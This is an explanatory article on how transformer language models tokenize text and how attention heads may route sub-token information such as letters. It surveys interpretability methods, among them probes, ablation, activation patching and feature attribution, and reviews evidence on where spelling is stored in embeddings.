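# Attention heads and the routing of sub-token information in transformer language models

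## Tokens, letters and what an attention head does

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next piece, given the passage so far. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at a single position. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, want to know what each head does. Some heads may move information about the letters, sounds and lengths of words. Text enters the model in pieces that are usually longer than a letter, so this information has to come from inside the model and reach the position where the next prediction depends on it.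 Particular heads may specialise in moving it, or many heads may do so alongside their other work.

*How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), a post on Legoktm's blog, explains that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and passes on the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. The model receives only those numbers, and nothing in 15717 indicates that "berry" has two r's. In the exchange that prompted the post, ChatGPT counted two r's in "strawberry", which has three. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the most advanced models of November 2025 answered the original question correctly but could still get slight variations wrong. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on that question.

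### How text becomes tokens

A tokenizer is a separate program that cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) compares the options on the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Single characters give a sequence of 36 tokens. Whole words give only 7, but they require a very large vocabulary, which still has no entries for newly coined words. Current practice is to use subwords. Common words get their own tokens, fragments such as "ing" and "pre" cover much of the rest, and single characters stay in the vocabulary so that every string can be represented.

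The usual way to choose the subwords is byte-pair encoding. It starts from the smallest units, finds which two neighbours occur together most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is big enough. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

Tokenizers split words based on frequency, and the results can look arbitrary. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "girlfriend", which is split into "girl" and "friend", and "organizing", which is split into "organ" and "izing", while "measurement" stays whole. Tokenizers also differ between models. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows that GPT-2's older tokenizer turns "Tokenization" into tokens 30,642 and 1,634. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. In an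 example from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), " Ralph" in the middle of a sentence can therefore be one token, while "Ralph" after an opening quotation mark is split into "R" and "alph". A model may then have to treat one token and a pair of tokens as the same name.

The model does not directly observe the characters in a token (*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, 2026). According to *CUTE* (2024), a benchmark of character-level tasks, the model can learn about them only by inferring them from context during training. Text that spells out words letter by letter would help, as would rhyming poems.

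### Embeddings, the residual stream and the MLP

The model uses the token number only to select a row of the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts. In Barolo's example, "cat" is related to "dog" and not to "democracy". No part of the vector is reserved for letters. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model learns a distinction between inputs only if it helps predict the next token. Spelling sometimes helps, as with abbreviations and rhymes, so one would expect the vectors to contain some information about it.

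The embedding then passes through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream, and there is one for each token position. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Components take their input from it through a matrix multiplication and add their output back in. That output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

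The MLP takes the vector $x$ at one position and computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

in the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector, the function $g$ acts on each number separately (a simple choice sets negative numbers to zero), and $W_{\text{out}}$ brings the result back to the width of the stream. Because of $g$, an MLP can respond to a combination of things in a way that no single matrix could. It can activate something for "Golden" together with "Gate" that neither word would activate alone.

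The MLP formula contains no other position, so no MLP can move a fact about the letters of "berry" from the stream at "berry" to the next word. The model makes its prediction from the stream at the last position, where the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Information at earlier positions can influence that prediction only through attention heads. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, a head in layer 3 can use the earlier streams only as they stand at layer 3, so it cannot use a letter fact that an MLP retrieves in layer 10.

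### The attention head

A head has four matrices, all set by training. From the vector $x_i$ at the current position it computes a query, and from every position $j$ up to and including the current one a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

It compares the query with each key by a dot product and divides by the square root of $d_h$, the length of these vectors (often 64 or 128). The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

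$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ are the head's attention pattern. The head mixes the values in those proportions, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts the mixture into a vector that the layer adds to the current stream:

$$\text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

For example, suppose the tokens are "str", "aw" and "berry", and each stream holds four numbers: whether the token opens a word (1 or 0), how many r's it has, an arbitrary code identifying the token, and an empty slot. (In real streams, which have no labelled slots, a property is more like a direction across many of the numbers.) The head has $d_h = 1$, so the division changes nothing. Its $W_K$ picks out the first number, and its $W_Q$ multiplies the code by 0.75, giving a query of 3 at "berry".

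| Token | Stream | Key | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| str | (1, 1, 6, 0) | 1 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.909 |
| aw | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.045 |
| berry | (0, 2, 4, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.045 |

Suppose that $W_V$ picks out the code. The values are 6, 1 and 4, and the mixture is 0.909 × 6 + 0.045 × 1 + 0.045 × 4, or about 5.68, which is close to the 6 that stands for "str". If $W_O$ puts this into the empty slot, the stream at "berry" becomes (0, 2, 4, 5.68), which includes an approximate record of the word's first token.

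If only $W_V$ changes, so that it picks out the number of r's instead, the attention pattern stays the same. The values become 1, 0 and 2, their mixture is 1.00 (a round number only by coincidence), and the stream at "berry" becomes (0, 2, 4, 1). The stream now holds the count of two r's from "berry" and one from "str", which a later MLP could add to get three.

If instead $W_V$ still reads the code but $W_Q$ is zero, all the scores are zero and each token gets a weight of one third. The head then outputs 3.67, the average of the three codes, which doesn't identify any token.

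### Where a head reads and what it copies

Queries and keys determine where a head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues call the two "completely separable" and combine the four matrices into two products, $W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T}$ for where the head reads and $W_V W_O$ for what it copies. If we run the model once to record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen, each head in the second run only applies a fixed linear map to the vectors it reads.

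The separation has a drawback, which they work out for a model with a single layer. If one head reads from "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copies from "keep" cannot depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at".

An attention pattern therefore shows where a head reads from, but not what information it moves. A high weight doesn't even guarantee that the head moves anything, because, as Ferrando and colleagues warn, attention weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. In the example above, a head that copies the number of r's and puts a weight of 0.9 on "aw" delivers 0.9 × 0 = 0 from that token. A head can also change the information it reads before delivering it. Beckmann and Queloz note that the value and output matrices can themselves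 retrieve associated information, although the MLPs, which contain more than two thirds of a model's parameters, are more likely to do this.

### Joining pieces and carrying letters

"Routing below the word level" can mean two different tasks, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the other.

One job of attention heads is to join the pieces of a split word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) use the example of "table", which can reach a model as one token or as "ta" and "ble". When the word is split, the model has to build a representation of the whole word from the fragments, which researchers call detokenization. Since a head can read only from its own position or earlier ones, the natural place to do this is the last piece, "ble", which has to receive information about "ta".

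The other job is to carry character information (facts about the letters inside a token) from that token to the position where the model uses it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studies letter counting with prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The answer depends on the letters in "apple", but the model has to produce it at "is". Information about a token's sound or its length in characters also has to be moved to where the model uses it.

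A head need not carry information about letters even if it reliably sends information from "ta" to "ble" and the model loses the word "table" without it. The "ble" position only has to receive the identity of the previous token, and a later MLP can map that combination to the vector for "table" without any information about the letters "t" or "a". The same mechanism would work just as well if "ta" were replaced in the vocabulary with an arbitrary picture and the model were retrained. In the toy example, this is the head that copies the code.

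In the prompt about "apple", a joining head has nothing to join if the model's vocabulary has "apple" as a single token, but information about its two p's still has to reach the end of the prompt.

The jobs can still interact. A token's identity determines its letters, so once a joining head has passed the identity of "ta" to "ble", a later component could look up the letters at that position. The joining head would then have helped with a spelling task. But looking up the letters and moving the result to the end of a prompt are two further steps, and each would need its own evidence.

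### What would count as specialisation

A specialised head should have a consistent reading pattern. A previous-token head, for instance, reads mainly from the position just before the current one, whatever the text is about. The head should also move identifiable content, such as the identity of the last token or its first letter. Researchers can check this with, for example, a probe, which is a small classifier trained to recover the property from the head's output. Finally, the head should have a causal effect on behaviour, so removing its output (ablation) or swapping in its output from another text (activation patching) should measurably change the model's performance on the relevant task.

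The causal test matters most. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) concerns models of database tables, but its rule that functional specialisation "must be established by intervention" applies to text too. The effect must also be selective. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) counts it as strong evidence when removing heads impairs one ability and leaves others intact. If ablating a head destroys every other ability along with spelling, the head may be important without having much to do with letters.

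A head can meet one of these tests and fail another. A previous-token head has a highly regular attention pattern but may carry no information about letters. A probe may recover the number of r's from a head's output even if no later layer uses it. Beckmann and Queloz discuss this gap between recoverable and used information for representations in general, and cite recent work that counts a feature as representing something only if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour. They also explain how a single head can perform several functions, so a head may carry first letters in a rhyming poem and do something unrelated in a contract. Researchers call such a head polysemantic, and whether it counts as specialised depends on how much of what it does involves letters.

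Negative results also need careful interpretation. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may appear to play no role in a task because another head reads from the same token and does the same work. Ablating only one of the two may leave the model able to spell as well as before.

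## How researchers trace what a head carries

In the prompt "The number of a's in apple is", an attention head might carry information about letters from "apple" to "is". No single method can show where the head reads, what it copies and whether the answer depends on it, so most studies combine several methods.

### Attention patterns and token contributions

The easiest method is to run the model on some text and see which tokens each head attends to. A program can do the first pass. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) sorts heads by an induction score, among other measures. An induction head continues repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B. The score is the average weight that a head puts on such tokens in ordinary text. It only counts exact repeats, so it misses heads that match on something looser, such as a rhyme.

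A readable attention pattern is weak evidence that a head matters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes an experiment that removed each of the 48 heads of a six-layer transformer in turn. Performance dropped substantially in 17 of the 48 cases. Some heads with clear patterns were dispensable, while some with unreadable patterns were critical.

A better measure takes into account what the head copies. Its output $o_i$ is a sum with one term $a_{ij}\tilde v_j$ for each token it reads, where $\tilde v_j = v_j W_O$ is the token's value after the output matrix. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define the share of the output that comes from token $j$ as

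$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

A token's share of a head's output is the product of its attention weight, the length of its vector relative to the output's, and how closely the two vectors align. The shares add up to one, and a token whose vector points against the output gets a negative share. In an invented example, a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the first token, whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 on "apple", whose vector has length 2 and points the same way. Multiplying weight by length gives 0.08 and 0.40, so "apple" supplies 83% of the output with 20% of the attention.

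Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested contribution weights by deleting the tokens with the highest weights and measuring how much worse four language models became at predicting text. Contribution weights identified the important tokens better than the alternatives did, and raw attention weights did worst.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use a measure based on distance. If $y$ is the sum of several vectors, the importance of one of them, $z$, is proportional to

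$$\max(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z - y\rVert_1,\ 0)$$

so a vector close to the total counts for a lot and one that opposes it counts for nothing. They start at the prediction and work backwards, keeping only the connections above a threshold. This takes one run of the model, and they report 5 seconds for a task on which a search by repeated interventions took 8 minutes. Neither measure identifies the content, though. "Apple" could supply 83% of a head's output and the output could be about fruit.

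### Probes and the logit lens

Researchers train probes to find out whether a head carries information about letters. Datta and colleagues use a linear probe, $z = Wh$, which turns a vector $h$ from the residual stream into one score for each possible letter count. No word appears in both the training and the test data, so the probe can't succeed by memorising words. But it could still get part of its accuracy from something other than letters, such as word length, since words with two p's tend to be longer than words with none.

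The probe's position also matters. Success at "apple" shows that the count is available there, while success at "is" shows that the count has reached that token. But the stream sums the outputs of many components, so probing it can't identify the head that delivered the count. Researchers have to probe the head's own output to do that.

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied heads that mattered for arithmetic, dates and similar tasks in three models. Probes on groups of five heads identified the task type with 0.76 to 0.93 accuracy. Using control prompts, Quirke found that the strongest directions in the heads' outputs sometimes reflected the prompt's surface form instead of the computation it required.

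The logit lens needs no training. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer, normalises it, and applies the unembedding matrix as if the model ended there. Datta and colleagues apply it before each layer's attention heads and again before its MLP, so any change between those two points comes from the heads.

The same idea works for one component. The final stream is the sum of everything the components added, so (leaving normalisation aside) the logit of a token $w$ is a sum as well, and component $c$ contributes

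$$f^{c}(x)\,W_U[:,w]$$

where $f^c(x)$ is the component's output at the last position and $W_U[:,w]$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for $w$. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. Researchers usually apply it to a logit difference. In the version that Datta and colleagues use, this is the logit of the correct count minus the average logit of the two most probable wrong ones:

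$$\Delta = L(\text{correct}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\text{wrong}_1) + L(\text{wrong}_2)\big)$$

Both techniques detect only information that later layers don't need to process further. A head in layer 5 could deliver the letters of "apple" for an MLP in layer 20 to turn into a count, and the head's direct attribution would be close to zero. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, note that the readout gets worse with distance from the output.

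### Ablation

To test whether the model uses what a head delivers, researchers ablate the head. They have to put something in place of its output, and there are several options:

- Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many prompts, which keeps what those prompts have in common.
- Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other prompt, such as the same question about a different word.
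- Noise ablation uses the output on a perturbed input.
- Optimal ablation, in the terms of *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), uses a constant that the researchers learn.

Ferrando and colleagues warn that replacing a head's output with zeros or noise can push the model into states it never reaches on real text. Any drop in performance may then have little to do with the missing information.

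Ahmad and colleagues go further and treat every ablation as a dose. Take two prompts with opposite answers, and let $a$ and $a'$ be a component's activation on each, with midpoint $m$. Replacing $a$ by some value $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

An untouched model is at $\lambda = 1$, a model with no signal about the answer is at 0, and a full swap is at −1. Suppose the activation is 5 on the original prompt and 3 on the other. The midpoint is 4, so setting the activation to zero gives $\lambda = 2(4-0)/(3-5) = -4$. Zero ablation therefore moves the activation two and a half times as far as the swap would. It might give a different $\lambda$ on another pair of prompts, so the effects of zeroing two heads aren't directly comparable.

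Quirke measures an ablation's selectivity as the damage to the target task minus the largest damage to any other task. Quirke screened 18 combinations of model and task family, and in 13 of them a set of five heads passed cleanly.

### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts three runs of the model. The first run uses a clean prompt, "The number of a's in apple is", and stores the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt with a different answer. Datta and colleagues change the word ("ada" for "apple"), the letter in question, or both. The third run repeats the corrupted prompt, but with one activation copied in from the clean run. In all three runs they measure the logit difference for the clean prompt's answer, here 1, and turn the three values into a restoration score:

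$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

In an invented example, the logit difference is 2.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one. Patching a head raises it from −1.0 to −0.85. The score is

$$\frac{-0.85 - (-1.0)}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{0.15}{3.0} = 0.05$$

so the head restores 5% of the gap. A score of 1 would mean that it restores all of it, and a negative score that it makes the right answer less likely.

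The score is unreliable when the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is small, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. If the gap were only 0.1, a random fluctuation of 0.05 would look like 50% restoration. Datta and colleagues therefore keep only pairs with a gap above 0.5 and a clean logit difference above zero.

What a high score means depends on the choice of corruption. "Ada" differs from "apple" in its letters, meaning and length, so a head that copies the identity of the whole word could restore the answer as well as one that copies letters. To tell these two cases apart, one could patch in the head's output from a different word with the same number of a's. If that also restores the answer, the head probably carries the count.

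*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a control of this kind, with donor prompts that follow the same rule but contain different tokens, and a second control that patches randomly chosen heads. Quirke shows why such controls matter. In one model's clock-time problems, removing five heads damaged performance, and restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, which suggested that this head carries the instruction to add. Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209, but the increase was 1.338 in the control, where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the head was transferring general context.

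### Patching layers, heads and parts of heads

Patching the whole residual stream at one position and layer shows where information is. If the clean stream restores the answer at "apple" in early layers and at "is" in late ones, the information moved between those layers. Patching single heads helps identify which component moved it. *HydraHead* (2026) saves computation by first patching all the heads of a layer together, then testing heads individually only in the layers that the first step shows to be important.

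Researchers can also patch part of a head. Replacing its query at "is" changes what the keys are compared with, and replacing its keys changes which positions match. Replacing its values changes what the head copies but leaves the attention pattern the same. If only replacing the values restores the answer, the head was already attending to the right position in the corrupted run but copying the wrong content.

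In many recent models, several heads share the same keys and values, so patching a key or value can alter all of those heads at once. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* avoids this by patching each head's mixture of values just before the output matrix, but this method doesn't separate which positions the head attends to from what it copies.

Datta and colleagues use "attention head tracing" in the abstract of their letter-counting paper as a loose name for a combination of these steps. They patch the heads one by one, then inspect the attention patterns of those with a restoration score of at least 0.3. This cut-off favours heads that have a large effect on their own. If ten heads each restored a tenth of the answer, none would be inspected.

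### Attribution through features

Luger and colleagues' HeadVis is an interactive tool for a different approach, which they applied to Claude Haiku 3.5 and also released for open models. It relies on features: directions in the model's vectors that a separately trained network has learned to pick out, and that often correspond to something a person can name. If the stream at the current position is roughly a sum of features $\sum_m f_m d_m$ and the stream at an earlier position is $\sum_n g_n d_n$, the attention score splits into one term for each pair:

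$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{m}\sum_{n} f_m\, g_n\, (d_m W_Q)\cdot(d_n W_K)$$

The largest terms in the sum show which property of the current position matched which property of the earlier one. A similar sum for the value and output matrices pairs features at the earlier position with features in the head's output, which shows what the head copied.

This method can explain attention patterns that are baffling on their own. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". The attribution showed a match between an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambia feature that an earlier head had written at "a". Luger and colleagues tested this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries, the median was 0.27. The head seems to respond to a country that doesn't fit the rest of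 the text.

The method handles one pair of positions at a time, so it can't show competition between positions, such as when a head reads from one kind of token if it is present and from another kind otherwise. It explains individual examples but doesn't give a rule that predicts new ones. It also describes only the head's input and output, so researchers need ablation or patching to test whether the model's answer depends on them.

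### Reading the weights

Some questions don't require running the model at all. In GPT-2, the vector that enters the first layer is the sum of a token embedding $e$ and a position embedding $p$. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, substitute this sum into the formula for the attention score and multiply it out. Before the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, it becomes

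$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^{\mathsf T} + p_i W p_j^{\mathsf T} + p_i W e_j^{\mathsf T} + e_i W p_j^{\mathsf T}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^{\mathsf T} + b\, p_j^{\mathsf T}}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $W$ is the product of the query and key matrices, $b$ comes from a constant that GPT-2 adds to its queries, and $\sigma$ is the factor by which the model normalises each vector. The term with two $e$'s measures how strongly a head connects two tokens regardless of their positions, and researchers can compute it for any pair in the vocabulary. The term with two $p$'s and the one with $b$ and $p$ capture preferences for certain positions, such as nearby ones.

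The decomposition doesn't require choosing prompts, so the result can't depend on a bad choice. But it only works in the first layer, because after that each stream already contains information from the rest of the text.

For later layers, Ferrando and Voita break the product $W_V W_O$ into separate directions and look up which tokens each one makes more likely. Some heads that are active on computer code promote "iOS" and "Xcode". These labels can misrepresent a component's role. Ahmad and colleagues used the weights to pick out directions, mostly single neurons, that promote or suppress words for true and false. When they intervened on these directions, they found that only one or two in each of four models carried the model's classification of a statement as true or false. Of the rest, some had no effect in normal operation and others pushed the opposite way.

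### High attention with little influence

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, called an attention sink. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that these tokens contribute very little to the output because their value vectors are short and tend to point away from the others. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process images. In several model families, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied 3% to 16% of the length of the output vector, and removing them barely changed its direction. But removing them changed the direction a great deal in some layers of Gemma-4, so it isn't safe to ignore sinks without checking.

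Anyone who reads attention patterns can make this error. Head tracing reduces the risk because patching has already shown that the head matters, but the token with the highest attention weight still may not have supplied the useful information.

### Heads that stand in for one another

Suppose a toy model has to decide whether a word contains a z. Three heads each copy a "z is present" signal from the word to the end of the prompt, and a later MLP answers "yes" if at least one signal arrives. The logit difference in favour of "yes" is then 2.0, and it is −1.0 if none arrives.

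| Run | Signals that arrive | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt ("pizza") | 3 | 2.0 |
| Clean, one head ablated | 2 | 2.0 |
| Clean, two heads ablated | 1 | 2.0 |
| Clean, all three ablated | 0 | −1.0 |
| Corrupted prompt ("pasta") | 0 | −1.0 |
| Corrupted, one head restored | 1 | 2.0 |

Restoring any one of the heads in the corrupted run gives a restoration score of 1, even though ablating them one at a time would suggest that none of them has any effect.

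Researchers call the first kind of test noising and the second denoising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effects measured by the two tests differ by an interaction term, which measures how much a head's effect depends on the rest of the model. In the toy case, denoising gives each head an effect of 3 and the interaction is −3, so noising gives 0.

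This happens in GPT-2. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and some of its heads copy that name. Others do little until those heads are removed and then take over, so noising gives them low scores. Denoising has the opposite weakness, because a head that only helps when other heads are working scores near zero if it is the only one restored. A head that brings the letters of "apple" to the end of a prompt could score near zero for this reason if a different head brings the letter to count.

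The two tests rank heads almost identically when the clean and corrupted prompts differ by a word or so, but the correlation between the rankings fell as low as 0.10 when the prompts were less similar. The scores of individual heads also don't sum to the effect of ablating those heads together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 reduced the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads known to matter for the task reduced it by about 4.7.

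Ahmad and colleagues argue that a backup component is already counteracting the first component before an ablation, rather than switching on afterward. The ablation removes the effect it was counteracting. Seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test behaved this way. Under either explanation, ablating a single head can understate what it does, and the practical solution is to test groups of heads and to patch in both directions.

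### Narrow prompts

Ablation, patching and probes all need a set of prompts, usually built for one task, so the results can't show what a head does elsewhere. Luger and colleagues found that a head known for measuring the width of lines also did two unrelated things. They also wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of which was in a different country. In 98% of them, one head at the country's name read more from the foreign city than from any of the others. On ordinary text, this pattern fit only some of the examples, and some had nothing to do with places.

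The choice of corrupted prompt can limit patching just as much. Ferrando and Voita studied a task in which GPT-2 must complete "from the year XXYY to the year XX" with a later year. Earlier work had used years ending in 01 as the contrast. By Ferrando and Voita's measure, the heads that compare numbers were about as important on the 01 prompts as in the original task, since the model still has to find a number above 01. With 00 as the contrast, those heads were less important than in the original task. Patching only detects what differs between the two prompts, so it misses a head that does the same work in both.

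Researchers can compute feature attributions and token contributions on any text, which makes this error easier to avoid. The error recurs if they look at only a handful of examples.

### Averages that cancel

A head that restores 0.4 of the answer on half the prompts and −0.4 on the other half has an average score of zero, the same as a head that does nothing. Datta and colleagues weight each score by its size:

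$$\text{Aggregate} = \frac{\sum_i |s_i|\, s_i}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

This prevents dilution but not cancellation. A head that scores 0.4 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest gets 0.4 instead of 0.04, although the higher score hides how rarely the head matters. Scores of 0.4 and −0.4 still average to zero.

Connections that support the right answer on one prompt can favour the wrong answer on another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) took the set of connections that mattered for one prompt in GPT-2 and applied it to another prompt for the same task. On the second prompt, the probability difference in favour of the right answer was 0.12 with the full model and −0.22 with the borrowed connections. The transfer worked fairly well in the other direction, giving 0.26 compared with 0.34 for the first prompt's own connections. Any method that reports one number per head,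 such as average ablation damage or average contribution weight, can hide such differences between prompts. Reporting the spread of scores across prompts would reveal them.

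## Where a token's letters are stored and how models retrieve them to spell

A head can copy the letters of "apple" only if the residual stream at "apple" contains them in some form. The embedding is the natural place to look first, because a token's spelling and its embedding are both the same in every context.

### Letters in the embedding

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, trained a separate probe for each letter of the alphabet. Each probe, a small MLP, predicted from a token's embedding whether the token contained that letter. Forms of the same word, such as "dictionary" and "dictionaries", were never split between the training and test data. The probes reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses) of 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and 84.3 for GPT-2. Guessing would score about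 50, because half of the tokens contained the letter, and probes given random vectors in place of GPT-J's embeddings scored 48.4.

The 93.7 average is probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that the headline figures match the original paper's results for the letter z alone. The scores by letter are also hard to reconcile with an average of 93.7, since rare letters such as q and z scored above 93 but u, a, o and e scored between 83 and 86.

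Sato and Sasano also controlled for length, since a long token is more likely to contain any given letter. When they matched the tokens with and without the letter for length, accuracy was 84.0% for GPT-J (88.0% without matching), 75.5% for GPT-2 and 67.1% for BERT. GPT-J's embeddings therefore contain a lot of information about which letters a token has, though less than the 88.0% figure suggests.

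None of this shows that the embedding contains the order of the letters. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) built a probe, a small language model that receives only a token's embedding and spells out the whole token one letter at a time. After training on 32,000 tokens, it correctly spelled 32.9% of 1,000 unseen tokens for GPT2-Medium, 31.8% for RoBERTa-Large and 40.9% for AraBERT-Large, an Arabic model. With random vectors in place of the embeddings, it spelled none correctly.

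Some of this success came from near neighbours, since a probe trained on "dog" can more easily spell "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed such neighbours from the training data, the score for GPT2-Medium fell to 16.5%. The probe could still recover the exact spelling of about one token in six from a vector that wasn't designed to store spelling.

### Changing the first letter in GPT-J

In a post on the forum LessWrong, MW and JB tried to find out whether GPT-J uses the letter information in its embeddings. They trained linear probes for letter presence, each of which amounts to a direction $w$ in embedding space. The probes did almost as well as Kaushal and Mahowald's MLPs. But they couldn't compare these results with GPT-J's own answers, because GPT-J output "yes" to almost every question about whether a word contains a letter.

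They therefore switched to first letters, which GPT-J named correctly for about 96.7% of tokens. Choosing whichever of the 26 first-letter directions was closest to the token's embedding gave the right letter for 98.7%. That figure covers all 46,893 tokens made up of ordinary letters, presumably including those used to train the probes, so it may overstate the method's accuracy.

Their interventions are better evidence. If $\hat w$ is the direction for the token's first letter, scaled to length one, they replaced the embedding $e$ with

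$$e' = e - k\,(e \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

and asked GPT-J for the first letter again. Setting $k = 1$ removes the component along the direction, and $k = 2$ reverses it. For an invented embedding (0.5, 2) and direction (1, 0), the result is (0, 2) at $k = 1$, (−0.5, 2) at $k = 2$ and (−2, 2) at $k = 5$.

At $k = 1$, GPT-J still gave the right letter for about 94.5% of roughly 1,000 tokens. At $k = 2$ it was wrong for 25.2%, and 91% of the wrong answers were other letters in the same token, most often the second. For "hatred", the answer changed from H to A at $k = 2$, while GPT-J's definition of the word stayed accurate up to $k = 10$. MW and JB also added the direction for a different letter to a token's embedding, and GPT-J gave the new letter in 94% of 300 trials.

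So the first-letter directions do affect GPT-J's answers, but the model must have another source for the letter. Choosing the closest direction starts to fail at an average $k$ of 1.14, whereas GPT-J kept answering correctly up to values about four times as large. For "contact", it still answered C at $k = 29$. The other source may be the token's identity, since the intervention leaves most of the embedding unchanged and a later MLP could use that part to look up the spelling.

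Linear probes also recover first letters from the layers after the embedding. *A is for Absorption* (2024) compared such probes with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to pick out features. In a Gemma model, no autoencoder's first-letter features matched the linear probes. A feature that seems to stand for a first letter can fail to activate on some words that begin with it, while a different feature carries the letter. Feature attributions for an attention head, like those in HeadVis, could therefore miss letter information that the head carries.

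### How letters get into the vectors

Writers rarely mention how a word is spelled, so it isn't obvious how embeddings come to contain spelling information. A little of it comes from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a vector that marks a word as an adverb also provides evidence that the word contains a y. When Kaushal and Mahowald gave their probes only grammatical features, the best average score was 61.2.

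They also proposed that models learn letters because the same word can be split into different tokens. GPT-J's tokenizer has a single token for " dictionary" with a space in front, but splits "dictionary" without the space into "d" and "ictionary", and the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". They estimated that a long word, with its variants and misspellings, has over 200 tokenizations in a large body of text. Learning the letters would be one general way to connect them. In a small experiment with simple word vectors, splitting 5% of the words at random raised the probe score from 63.2 to 66.0, but splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3. *StochasTok* applies the same idea to language model pretraining and reports that varied tokenization gives models more detailed spelling knowledge.

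The tokenizer's merge rules also give a model information about the letters in its tokens. Sato and Sasano replaced every letter in their training text at random, which left no real words, and trained a small model on it. Probes on the model's embeddings still scored 58.2%, compared with 66.7% for ordinary text. They scored 50.0%, which is chance, when the model received whole words as tokens. The information comes from the order of merges. For example, " abcd" can become " a" and "bcd" if the tokenizer joins b and c before c and d, but it becomes " ab" and "cd" if the order is reversed. The letters in tokens therefore affect which tokens follow each other, and the model learns those patterns from the sequence of token IDs.

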